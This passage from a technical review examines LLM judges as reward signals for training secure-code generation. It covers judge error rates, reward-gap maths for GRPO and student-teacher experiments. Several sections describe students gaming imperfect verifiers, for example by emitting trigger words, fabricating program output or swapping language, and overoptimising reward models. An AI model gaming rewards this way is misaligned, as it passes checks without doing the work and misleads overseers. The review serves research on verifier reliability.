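On every set, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision is barely above the 50% or so that a judge would get by flagging everything. On ProSec it caught 95% of the vulnerable programs but also flagged 94% of the secure ones, so a "vulnerable" verdict conveyed almost nothing. GPT-4.1 was more selective. On SVEN its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 32 points, but on PrimeVul the difference was only 11, although it knew which weakness to look for. (Wu and colleagues' own reward model is much smaller and had a slightly higher average F1 than either.)

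### The small judge that scored 95.5%

One result seems to contradict all this. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, as a judge to score the experiments in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. They compared it with larger models and two rule-based tools, CodeQL and ICD, on 400 vulnerable and 400 secure programs from the public dataset CyberNative.

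| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 95.5% | 97% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.1% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet | 61.4% | 90% | 67% |
| ICD | 60.9% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 91% | 76% |
| CodeQL | 50.2% | 38% | 37% |

The larger models again have high recall but raise far too many false alarms. The small judge had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of data. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues call CyberNative "in-distribution" for their judge. Such a judge can learn what this dataset labels as secure, including any habits of style that happen to separate its good examples from its bad ones. A general model has to apply its own standard, and may flag a problem in a "secure" example that the dataset's creators didn't consider.

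Xu and colleagues also tested the judge on 142 Python programs written by models and labelled by people. Its accuracy fell to 83.8%. It caught 47 of the 60 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 10 of the 82 secure ones, so its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 66 points. This result is still good, and it is more relevant to judging a student's output. But the test is small and covers one language, and Xu and colleagues report no scores for the larger models on these programs, so it is unclear how much of the judge's advantage over them holds outside CyberNative.

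Fine-tuning a model for security doesn't by itself make it a good judge. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 61 open models, including seven that developers had tuned for security work. On the 1,000 pairs, none of the seven had a recall more than 4 points above its false-alarm rate.

### Knowledge that a model lacks or doesn't apply

A judge may miss a weakness because it doesn't understand that type of weakness. The best evidence on which types are hard comes from tests of writing code, which is a different skill from judging it. So the results below indicate which weaknesses models handle badly, but they don't measure how often a judge would miss them.

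Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, regularly tests how securely models write code. Its October 2026 figures, reported in TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, cover 18 models, four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. The best two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, wrote secure code in 73% of tasks. The average was 62%, up from 56% in the previous report. Most of the gain came from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Veracode considers this the easiest of the flaws to fix by recognising a pattern. Models made no comparable progress on log injection, where they have to follow data through several functions. This agrees with the results in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*.

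Many failures seem to occur because the model has learned how to prevent a weakness but doesn't apply what it learned until the prompt names that weakness. Xu and colleagues had one model predict, from the coding task alone, which CWE categories were likely to matter, and passed those categories to the model writing the code. With a general instruction to write secure code, four open models produced programs that the small judge classified as safe 33.9% of the time. The figure rose to 91.2% when the prompt included the predicted weaknesses, their descriptions and recommended defences. It was 88.0% with only the numbers and names of the predicted weaknesses, and 44.2% with randomly chosen weaknesses.

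The size of that effect depends on the judge, which was trained on similar data. CWEval uses functional and security tests instead of a judge, and the improvement over a general security instruction was smaller on it. Averaged over six models, the share of tasks on which at least one of ten programs passed both kinds of test rose from 61.9% to 69.6%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk found something similar in models acting as judges. For six small open models, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which function in a pair was vulnerable. On pairs of similar length, the probe ranked the two functions correctly 78% of the time. The same models' written verdicts were at chance for three models and 55% to 57% correct for the others. A classifier that only counted words in the code reached 64%, so part of the probe's success came from the surface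 of the text. The probe's signal also tends to follow code that a patch adds, so it may detect extra checks without representing whether they are needed. Even so, the models' activations contained information that distinguished the two functions, and their written verdicts mostly did not reflect it.

### Context that is not in the code

No judge, however capable, can detect certain other flaws from the program alone. Theori, a security company, had models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own testing platform. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the team expected to find injection flaws everywhere and found very few. The models used parameterised queries without being asked, as in Version B of the invoice handler.

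The most common problem, at 21% of findings, was resource exhaustion. In these cases, the code let users request unlimited amounts of data, let them call the service as often as they liked, or did slow work that blocked everyone else. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, said that such flaws "require system-level understanding". Whether a function needs a limit depends on how many requests the service should handle and how large an uploaded file may be, and the code often contains neither number.

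Access control failed more often as the applications grew. Flaws that let a user reach data beyond their permissions, like the one in Version B, made up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large content management system that the models had rewritten from older code. Checking that an invoice belongs to the user is easy when one function handles invoices, but an application with hundreds of entry points has to enforce the same rule everywhere, and a few gaps remain.

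Theori's scanner reported 8,827 problems. After the team merged duplicates and built working exploits to confirm the rest, 434 were left. An unknown share of the drop came from duplicates, so the ratio doesn't measure the scanner's precision, but it gives an idea of how much checking is needed to get from raw alarms to confirmed vulnerabilities. An online teacher's alarms go into the reward without that checking.

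Lack of context also affects the benchmarks. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection which found that many functions labelled vulnerable are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Pinzger and colleagues replaced four of their pairs because the flaw was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions. Such cases are a good reason to let a judge search the project, but most of the training described so far has no project to search, because the student writes one program in answer to one prompt. If the prompt doesn't say that invoices are private, even a larger teacher has to guess. Writing the ownership rules and limits into the training prompts would probably help more with this kind of error than changing the judge.

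### The wording of the question

A judge's tendency to flag too much code as insecure depends partly on how it is prompted. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade code from a model that an attacker had trained to write vulnerabilities on cue. They had to phrase the prompt carefully to stop Gemini from "nitpicking and judging all code to be insecure".

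Easley and Farquhar's prompt makes the question much narrower. It gives Gemini the task, one secure and one insecure answer, both labelled, and the program to grade. Gemini must judge whether the program contains a genuine attempt to deal with one highlighted concern or no countermeasures. Easley and Farquhar warn it that a fairly small model wrote the code, so other, unintended vulnerabilities are likely, and tell it to focus on the highlighted one. They say that the verdicts then agreed reasonably well with human judgment, but they checked this only informally and give no error rates for either wording.

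Wu and colleagues tested a milder version of the same idea by naming the weakness in the prompt, which raised their trained reward model's average precision from 54% to 59% and its recall from 79% to 81%. How the verdict is extracted from the answer seems to matter less. When Cichoń and Dmitruk had other models read the full answers instead of using only the verdict line, the typical model's share of correct pairs changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

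A narrow question reduces false alarms by telling the judge what to ignore, but in training it can also let real flaws pass. Suppose the highlighted concern for the invoice handler is SQL injection. Version B uses a placeholder, so it passes, and under Easley and Farquhar's wording the judge should disregard the missing ownership check as one of the other vulnerabilities. Even a program that tried to prevent injection and failed could pass, because the judge only has to decide whether the program made an attempt. This wording was reasonable for their purpose, which was to detect whether a model was inserting flaws deliberately, but a teacher that used the same question would miss every weakness its prompt didn't name.

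## How the judge's errors limit what the student can learn

A judge that misses a third of the vulnerable programs and rejects half of the secure ones may still be good enough for training if its errors are random. The student receives many thousands of verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out. More verdicts don't remove errors that recur on the same kind of code, and the student can learn to exploit them.

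### The reward gap

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a "secure" verdict and 0 for a "vulnerable" one. Let $a$ be its false-alarm rate and $p$ its false-pass rate. Secure code then earns $1-a$ on average, and vulnerable code earns $p$. The difference is the *reward gap*:

$$J = (1 - a) - p = 1 - a - p$$

A perfect judge has a gap of 1, and a judge that flips a coin has a gap of 0. The invented judge with 20 false passes and 30 false alarms per 100 programs has a gap of 0.5. Because $1-p$ is the judge's recall, the gap also equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, the score used earlier for judges on patched pairs. (Statisticians know it as Youden's index.)

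In GRPO, only differences within a group matter. If a share $v$ of the student's programs is vulnerable, the average reward is $(1-v)(1-a) + vp$, which simplifies to $(1-a) - vJ$. Secure code therefore beats the average by $vJ$, and vulnerable code falls short of it by $(1-v)J$. GRPO divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. In a large group, a secure program's advantage thus exceeds a vulnerable program's, on average, by

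$$\frac{vJ + (1-v)J}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The student becomes more likely to write secure programs when the gap is positive, learns nothing on average when it is zero, and learns to write vulnerable code when it is negative.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies for a whole training run. In their simplest model, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

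$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, v^2 (1-v)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive while the student still writes both kinds of answer, so the sign of the gap alone decides whether the student gets better or worse.

The experimenters tested this on code correctness, not security. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems in groups of eight, using unit tests as the judge and flipping verdicts at random to produce different gaps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results are averages over five runs.

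| Reward gap | False alarms | False passes | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The factor $\sigma$ may explain why the two runs with a gap of 0.3 differ. When most answers are wrong, a judge that rejects all the wrong ones and most of the right ones gives very few passes, all of them correct. Having so few passes makes $\sigma$ small, which gives each pass a large advantage. Once most answers are right, by the same reasoning, the judge whose only errors are false passes should do better, because its rejections are rare and all correct. A student that starts out writing mostly insecure code should therefore tolerate random false alarms better than random false passes. Rad and colleagues present the difference between the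 runs as support for their formula for late training, but that formula favours the judge without false alarms, which did worse here.

### What random errors cost

In this model, a judge with any positive gap eventually leads to the same result as a perfect judge, but a judge with a gap of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. The experiments can't confirm that the results eventually match, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the curves were still apart.

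Other experiments also found that models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems with noisy rewards. With noise rates up to 20%, its average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, and at 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on faulty judges, cites a study in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without noise. But in the same study a Llama model collapsed at 30% noise. The gap at that rate is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so even for random errors the gap alone doesn't fully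 predict the result.

Random errors can also lower the final result if training includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the student from moving far from the model it was before training. The student stops improving when the penalty for changing further outweighs the gain in reward. Random errors shrink the difference in average reward between secure and insecure code, so the student settles at a lower level however long it trains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this result.

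The size of the loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. If a student starts out writing secure code half the time and trains with the judge whose gap is 0.5, the formula gives a final level of 73% at a weight of 1, compared with almost 100% for a perfect judge. At a weight of 0.2, the final level is 99.6%, so the judge's errors hardly matter.

If the judge's error rates are known, subtracting $p$ from each reward and dividing by $J$ recovers the true reward on average. GRPO would undo this correction, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply their correction after that step. With real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from data, it raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Rescaling cannot correct for a blind spot, because insecure code that the judge always passes still gets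 the same reward as secure code.

### A separate gap for each weakness

A positive average gap can hide a negative one. Recall the two judges with identical error counts, one that misses a fifth of each weakness and one that catches every injection but no missing ownership check. The first has a gap of 0.5 for both weaknesses. With the same false-alarm rate of 30%, the second judge's gaps are

$$J_{\text{injection}} = 1 - 0.3 - 0 = 0.7, \qquad J_{\text{ownership}} = 1 - 0.3 - 1 = -0.3$$

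This judge's overall gap is 0.5, the same as the first judge's. But a handler without the ownership check always earns a reward of 1, while secure code earns 0.7 on average, so this judge teaches the student to leave the check out. The gap for a weakness turns negative whenever the judge misses that weakness more often than it clears secure code, even if it catches some cases.

Suppose the student writes a GRPO group of eight invoice handlers. Three are like Version A (injection), four are like Version B (no ownership check) and one is like Version C (secure). The table shows each program's advantage under three judges.

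| | Perfect judge | Blind to ownership | Blind to ownership, and rejects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (3 programs) | −0.38 | −1.29 | −1.00 |
| Version B (4 programs) | −0.38 | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| Version C (1 program) | +2.65 | +0.77 | −1.00 |

In the middle column, five programs pass, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Version A gets a strongly negative advantage, and injection disappears over the following rounds. Versions B and C get the same advantage, so we might expect their ratio to stay at four to one.

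Version B gains on Version C because it appears four times as often and so gets four times as many updates in its favour. Rad and colleagues show that among answers with equal rewards, GRPO drifts towards whichever was most common at the start. If we treat the three versions as separate options in their equations, Version C falls from 12.5% of the student's programs to about 4% by the time Version A is down to 1%. Real programs share code, so an update for one version also changes the others, and the drift could be faster or slower. When Version A is gone, every handler passes, so all the advantages are zero and the student stops learning from this prompt before it has learned to add the missing check.

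The last column shows a worse outcome. The judge wrongly rejects Version C, perhaps because the second condition in the query looks odd, so training directly removes the only secure version.

### From precision and recall to a gap

Studies of vulnerability detection usually report precision and recall, which don't determine the gap unless one also knows what share $v$ of the test programs is vulnerable. Recall gives the number of correct alarms, and precision then gives the number of false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the number of secure programs yields

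$$a = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{v}{1-v}$$

Half of the PrimeVul functions in the comparison by Wu and colleagues are vulnerable. At that proportion, GPT-4.1's precision of 54.5% and recall of 66.4% mean that it flags 66.4% of the vulnerable functions and 55.4% of the others, a gap of 0.11. If only a quarter of the functions had been vulnerable, the same precision and recall would have meant a gap of 0.48.

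A value of 0.11 is small. If GPT-4.1 judges one secure and one vulnerable function and its errors are independent, it gives the secure one the higher reward 30% of the time, the vulnerable one the higher reward 19% of the time, and both the same reward the rest of the time. By Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, training with this judge would take about nine times as many steps as with a perfect one.

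The judge's blind spots are a bigger problem than slower training, which would be tolerable. GPT-4.1 cleared only 45% of the secure functions in this test. If its false-alarm rate is about the same for all types of weakness, the gap is negative for any type it misses more than 45% of the time. It missed 34% of the vulnerable functions overall, which makes the average gap only 0.11, so its miss rate for some types could easily be above 45%.

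The gap may be larger on a student's ordinary rollouts. The two functions in a PrimeVul pair are identical except for the patch, while eight independent attempts at one prompt usually differ more. For example, Version A joins strings, while Version C uses placeholders. GPT-4.1's gap was about 0.25 on the synthetic programs in ProSec, but those are also vulnerable programs and their fixes. None of the studies discussed here measured the same judge on both patched pairs and ordinary rollouts.

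Even if rollouts are easier to judge at first, they will probably get harder during training. The weaknesses that are easy for the judge to detect disappear early, and the remaining programs are like Versions B and C, which differ by a single condition. Gupta and Joshi cite a related measurement from outside reinforcement learning. A judge without access to reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing them became stronger. The judge's error rate before training may therefore be a poor predictor of its error rate at the end.

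### Errors that the student can learn to trigger

A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to design the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They gave two small models long sums of decimal numbers and added known errors to a perfect checker. With the unaltered checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

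Systematic false alarms mostly caused delay, because the models learned to avoid them. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

False passes did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and learning stalled well below the level of the clean run. Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the OLMo model levelled off at 64% correct, compared with 86% in the clean run (Gupta and Joshi). When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write Python-like code that it couldn't run and to make up the output.

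Before training, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage, under the true reward, of answers that contained a trigger. When a trigger was frequent, performance levelled off below the clean run if those answers were better than average and collapsed if they were worse. Rare triggers that came with worse answers faded away.

The trigger for the judge that misses ownership flaws is any parameterised query. In the group of eight, handlers with a placeholder are better on average than those without, because the only secure program has one. This resembles the "Certainly" case, so the student should learn to avoid injection but make no further progress on ownership. A judge that accepted comments such as "input validated by the caller" as evidence of security would be more dangerous, because the student can write a comment instead of a defence.

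These experiments also show that an average error rate predicts the result poorly. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted close answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to over- or underestimate.

Students don't exploit every systematic false pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding tasks whose unit tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and performance on separate tests didn't suffer noticeably. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Perhaps the students had no simple trick that worked across many tasks. Language-model judges seem easier to trick. Gupta and Joshi cite a run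 in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way.

A teacher's errors are probably closer to systematic than to random, because it tends to reach the same verdict when it reads similar code. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, using nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent observations:

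$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + (8-1) \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

By this measure, eight verdicts average out errors about as well as two independent ones would, so writing more programs per prompt helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Xin notes that part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others. The effect on the student also depends on which programs share the error. If the judge wrongly rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt, but if it wrongly passes only the four that lack an ownership check, the student learns to omit the check.

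### Filtering once and optimising against the judge

A judge can be useful as a filter and harmful as a reward. Suppose developers collect programs, keep those that the judge passes, and stop there. The share of secure code among the programs they keep is

$$\frac{(1-v)(1-a)}{(1-v)(1-a) + vp}$$

With GPT-4.1's error rates, filtering a half-vulnerable set raises the secure share from 50% to 57%. In the group of eight invoice handlers, the judge that misses ownership flaws passes the four copies of Version B and the one copy of Version C, so the secure share rises from one in eight to one in five. When the same judge supplies the reward in GRPO, the secure share falls to about 4%, as calculated above. The results differ because filtering removes the rejected programs without changing the proportions of the rest, while optimisation keeps shifting what the student writes towards whatever passes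 most reliably.

Judging the same program repeatedly would help if the judge's errors were random. Each independent pass from GPT-4.1 would multiply the odds that the program is secure by 0.446/0.336, or about 1.33, so ten passes in a row would raise even odds to 17 to 1. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

The decline that can follow from pushing too hard on an imperfect score is known as *overoptimisation*. The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They let one reward model play the part of the truth, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against those imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they simply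 picked the highest-scoring of many outputs. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, a measure of how far training has moved it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. A little calculus shows that the curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain is gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits preference training, which uses no separate reward model.

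Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a pass/fail judge that never rejects a correct answer but accepts some wrong ones. They find two effects that can raise the share of wrong answers among those that pass. First, each accepted wrong answer trains the student to produce more like it, and this effect strengthens as such answers become more common. Second, depending on the task, learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. If it instead favours correct answers over accepted wrong ones, it can outweigh the first effect.

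In a small simulation, the result depended on the share of wrong answers among those accepted at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. In a second experiment, a small language model was trained to replace digits according to given rules, with a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. At the start, 30% of the model's answers were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

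This setup is deliberately extreme because copying the hint is much easier than doing the task. A security judge can have a similar weakness if it accepts an easy imitation of a defence. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) provides a milder example. A small model trained on school mathematics and rewarded only for correct formatting reached a format score of 97%, but its accuracy improved only about a third as much as it did with an exact checker. When the exact checker's verdicts were flipped 10% of the time, the model still made nearly all of the improvement it made with the unaltered checker.

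### Why the training record cannot reveal a blind spot

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect the problem during training from the judge's verdicts alone. The student could write the same invoice handlers and receive the same verdicts in two possible worlds, one where invoices are private and Version B is vulnerable, and one where they are public and Version B is fine. The rewards and every update would then also be identical. A monitor that uses only this record and has no other information about security can't distinguish the two worlds, however much data it collects.

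The same argument applies to remedies. Moya and colleagues show that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers, because suppressing Version B would be a mistake in the second world. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, which can keep the student near its starting point but holds back good and bad changes alike.

Information from outside the judge helps. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues added *audits* that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct, and used them to steer the student away from wrong ones. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. For code security, an audit could be a human review or a working attack. The experiment's audits were always right, but anyone auditing real code would miss some flaws.

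Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### When the ceiling is strict

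*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states the limit most strictly: "A model cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge." The accompanying simulation supports a weaker claim. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picks the best of $N$ candidates. For any $N$, the quality of its picks improves half as much as a perfect judge's would, so it keeps improving as $N$ grows. If quality is normally distributed, choosing from 4,096 candidates with this judge is about as good as choosing from just under 20 with a perfect one. Because the judge's errors in this simulation are random, the same improvement takes more candidates but remains possible.

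A narrower version of the claim does hold. If the judge never distinguishes secure code from code with a particular weakness, the student can't learn that distinction from the reward. This limits how secure the trained student's code can be only if the training contains no other information about the weakness, the student writes the vulnerable version often enough for the reward to reinforce it, and what the student learns about other weaknesses doesn't carry over to this one.

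Ordinary training can violate any of these conditions. A functional test in which Ana requests someone else's invoice would distinguish Version B from Version C even if the security judge could not. Supervised examples that include ownership checks would also distinguish them. The token bonuses that Quan and colleagues use could help too, unless the teacher overlooks ownership altogether.

The student's starting habits also matter. If the group of eight had contained four copies of Version C and one of Version B, the same blind judge would have made Version C more common. The student would have become more secure even though the judge's rewards contained no information about ownership. A blind spot therefore tends to amplify whatever the student already does most, which helps with weaknesses it usually avoids but makes the others more common.

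Even a perfect judge would leave the student with limits. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the student sometimes produces. If the student writes an ownership check once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain one, so the judge can rarely reward it. Supervised training on secure examples beforehand can make such code common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

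## Experiments on whether students stay below their teachers

A teacher that judges code has to recognise a secure program but doesn't have to write one. A model that omits the ownership check when it writes an invoice handler may still approve of the check when a student includes it. A student that learns from verdicts could therefore write better code than its teacher, while a student that copies examples seems to have less room to do so. Most code security experiments that compare students with their teachers used teachers that wrote examples, but some of those students still beat their teachers, including the one trained on DiSCo.

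### Three teachers writing examples for the same students

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) changed the teacher while keeping the tasks and training settings the same. Their teachers write examples, and nothing judges the student's code during training. The teacher is given 1,327 Python tasks and prompted to list possible weaknesses, draft a program, then check and revise it. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code from the task alone, so that it considers security without being reminded.

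The teachers were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B (a reasoning model from Alibaba) and Qwen 32B-D (a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's output). The last two also served as students. The table gives CWEval scores in percent. The last column is the first score divided by the second.

| Student | Teacher | Programs that work and are secure | Working programs that are secure | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
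| QwQ 32B | none | 48.2 | 57.5 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.2 | 87.5 | 71 |
| QwQ 32B | QwQ 32B | 56.8 | 74.9 | 76 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 32B-D | 48.2 | 75.3 | 64 |
| Qwen 32B-D | none | 46.9 | 63.4 | 74 |
| Qwen 32B-D | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1 | 85.2 | 63 |
| Qwen 32B-D | QwQ 32B | 54.2 | 73.4 | 74 |
| Qwen 32B-D | Qwen 32B-D | 47.6 | 78.6 | 61 |

Wang and colleagues rank R1 first, QwQ second and Qwen 32B-D third, and conclude that stronger teachers generally work better. For both students, R1 has a large lead in the share of working programs that are secure. The order of the other two teachers depends on the measure. QwQ's students wrote more programs that both worked and were secure, but only because more of their programs worked. Qwen 32B-D's students had a slightly higher share of secure programs among those that worked.

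QwQ and Qwen 32B-D can be compared with their students because they took the same test, using the structured prompt they had used to write the examples. Of their programs, 60.7% of QwQ's and 48.1% of Qwen 32B-D's were working and secure. In all four pairings of these two models, the student scored below its teacher or within 0.1 points of it. Comparing R1's students with their teacher would need R1's own score.

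The most informative pairing is of a stronger student, QwQ, with a weaker teacher, Qwen 32B-D. With the structured prompt, QwQ can reach 60.7%, but after training on the teacher's examples it scored 48.2%, almost exactly the teacher's level. The share of its programs that worked fell from 84% to 64%, which is also the teacher's figure. QwQ could still program, since its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding, dropped by only 1.5 points. It seems to have learned the teacher's way of handling security-related tasks, including whatever made so many of the teacher's programs fail.

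A teacher that performs better doesn't always produce a better student. Wang and colleagues told the teacher which CWE categories applied to each task. This prompt was the best at getting secure code from an untrained model, but students trained on the resulting examples wrote clearly less secure code than those trained on examples from the structured prompt. A teacher that already knows the weakness doesn't search for it, so its examples don't show the student how to search. SRCode's prompts also sometimes name the weakness, which may improve the teacher's verdict but leave the student less prepared for tasks where the weakness isn't named.

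In another experiment, they trained QwQ only on examples about injection and related flaws and tested it on memory errors, and also did the reverse. The student improved both times. According to the abstract, it wrote working and secure code 9.9% more often on the memory tasks, though the corresponding table has a different figure and seems to have its rows mixed up. So a blind spot in the examples need not carry over to the student. A gap in the teacher's knowledge could be harder to overcome. Memory errors were not such a gap for R1, which may have mentioned them in its reasoning even when the task was about injection.

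### Repairs that neither the base model nor the teacher found

In *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the teacher again provides the examples, but the students see only those that pass execution tests. *CyberForge* is a pipeline that inserts vulnerabilities into real C and C++ projects. It keeps a vulnerability only if the project still passes its own tests and an attack script triggers the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. This produced 1,034 vulnerabilities in 80 projects. A teacher then tried to repair them, and the students learned from the attempts that passed.

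The students were the E4B (smallest), 12B and 31B versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. One teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which repaired 111 of the 150 real vulnerabilities in SEC-bench. The 31B student repaired 87 before training and 109 afterwards. On PatchEval, which has 230 repair tasks in other programming languages, the 31B student solved about 34 and the teacher about 30, a difference too small to mean much.

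Training changed which tasks the students could solve, which the overall scores don't show. The smallest student solved 9 SEC-bench tasks before training and 14 afterwards, but none of the original 9 were among the 14. Its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, could solve all 14. Some overlap is unsurprising, because the teacher solved 74% of the benchmark and tasks that are easy for a small model are probably easy for a larger one. But if the student had only been solving the easiest tasks, it should still have solved some of the original 9. Training apparently replaced the student's own methods with a partial copy of the teacher's. Of the tasks that the teacher could solve and the student could not solve before training, the student learned to solve only 14%.

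The 31B student still solved 79 of the 87 tasks its base model had solved, plus 20 that only the teacher had solved. It also solved 10 that neither its base model nor its teacher had. Some of those 10 may be luck, since an agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a student can't solve tasks its teacher can't. The small student's results suggest that its own capacity limited it more than the teacher did.

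The tests probably explain much of this. GPT-5.4-mini fails on some repairs, but its students never train on attempts that failed the tests, so the examples are better than the teacher's typical work. Lbath and colleagues also trained the 31B model on its own successful repairs. It went from 87 solved tasks to 97 with no stronger model involved, so the tests must have contributed information. *SecPI* did not filter the teacher's training examples with tests, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a filter in future work.

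Nearly all of the 12B model's improvement came from testing its edits on more tasks. Before training, it edited code repeatedly but tested an edit on only 20.7% of tasks. After training, it did so on 82.7%, while its success rate on the tasks where it tested an edit barely changed. A student can thus gain a good deal from a teacher without learning anything new about security. The 31B model already tested its edits on most tasks before training, and it improved mainly by producing better repairs.

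(Lbath and colleagues also point out that two 31B students, one from each teacher, together solved 82.0% of SEC-bench, more than GPT-5.4-mini's 74.0%. That comparison gives the students two attempts at each task and the teacher one.)

### A classifier trained on another model's labels

A teacher can also label a fixed dataset, which is closer to judging than to writing examples. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as one of seven kinds of harmful request. They then trained much smaller classifiers on those labels and tested them on a set whose labels did not come from the teacher. The study concerns harmful prompts, not code, but small security judges can learn from a large model in the same way.

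| Classifier | Parameters | Misses, of 5,761 harmful prompts | False alarms, of 600 harmless prompts | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 1,520 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1,683 | 23 | 0.67 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 1,319 | 62 | 0.67 |

DistilBERT missed about 200 fewer harmful prompts than its teacher, so the teacher's misses were not a hard limit on the student's. But it also raised twice as many false alarms. The training gave extra weight to the harmful categories because they were rare, which makes a classifier more likely to flag a prompt. On the last measure, the reward gap each model would have as a judge, both students are slightly below the teacher. DistilBERT seems to have traded misses for false alarms without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

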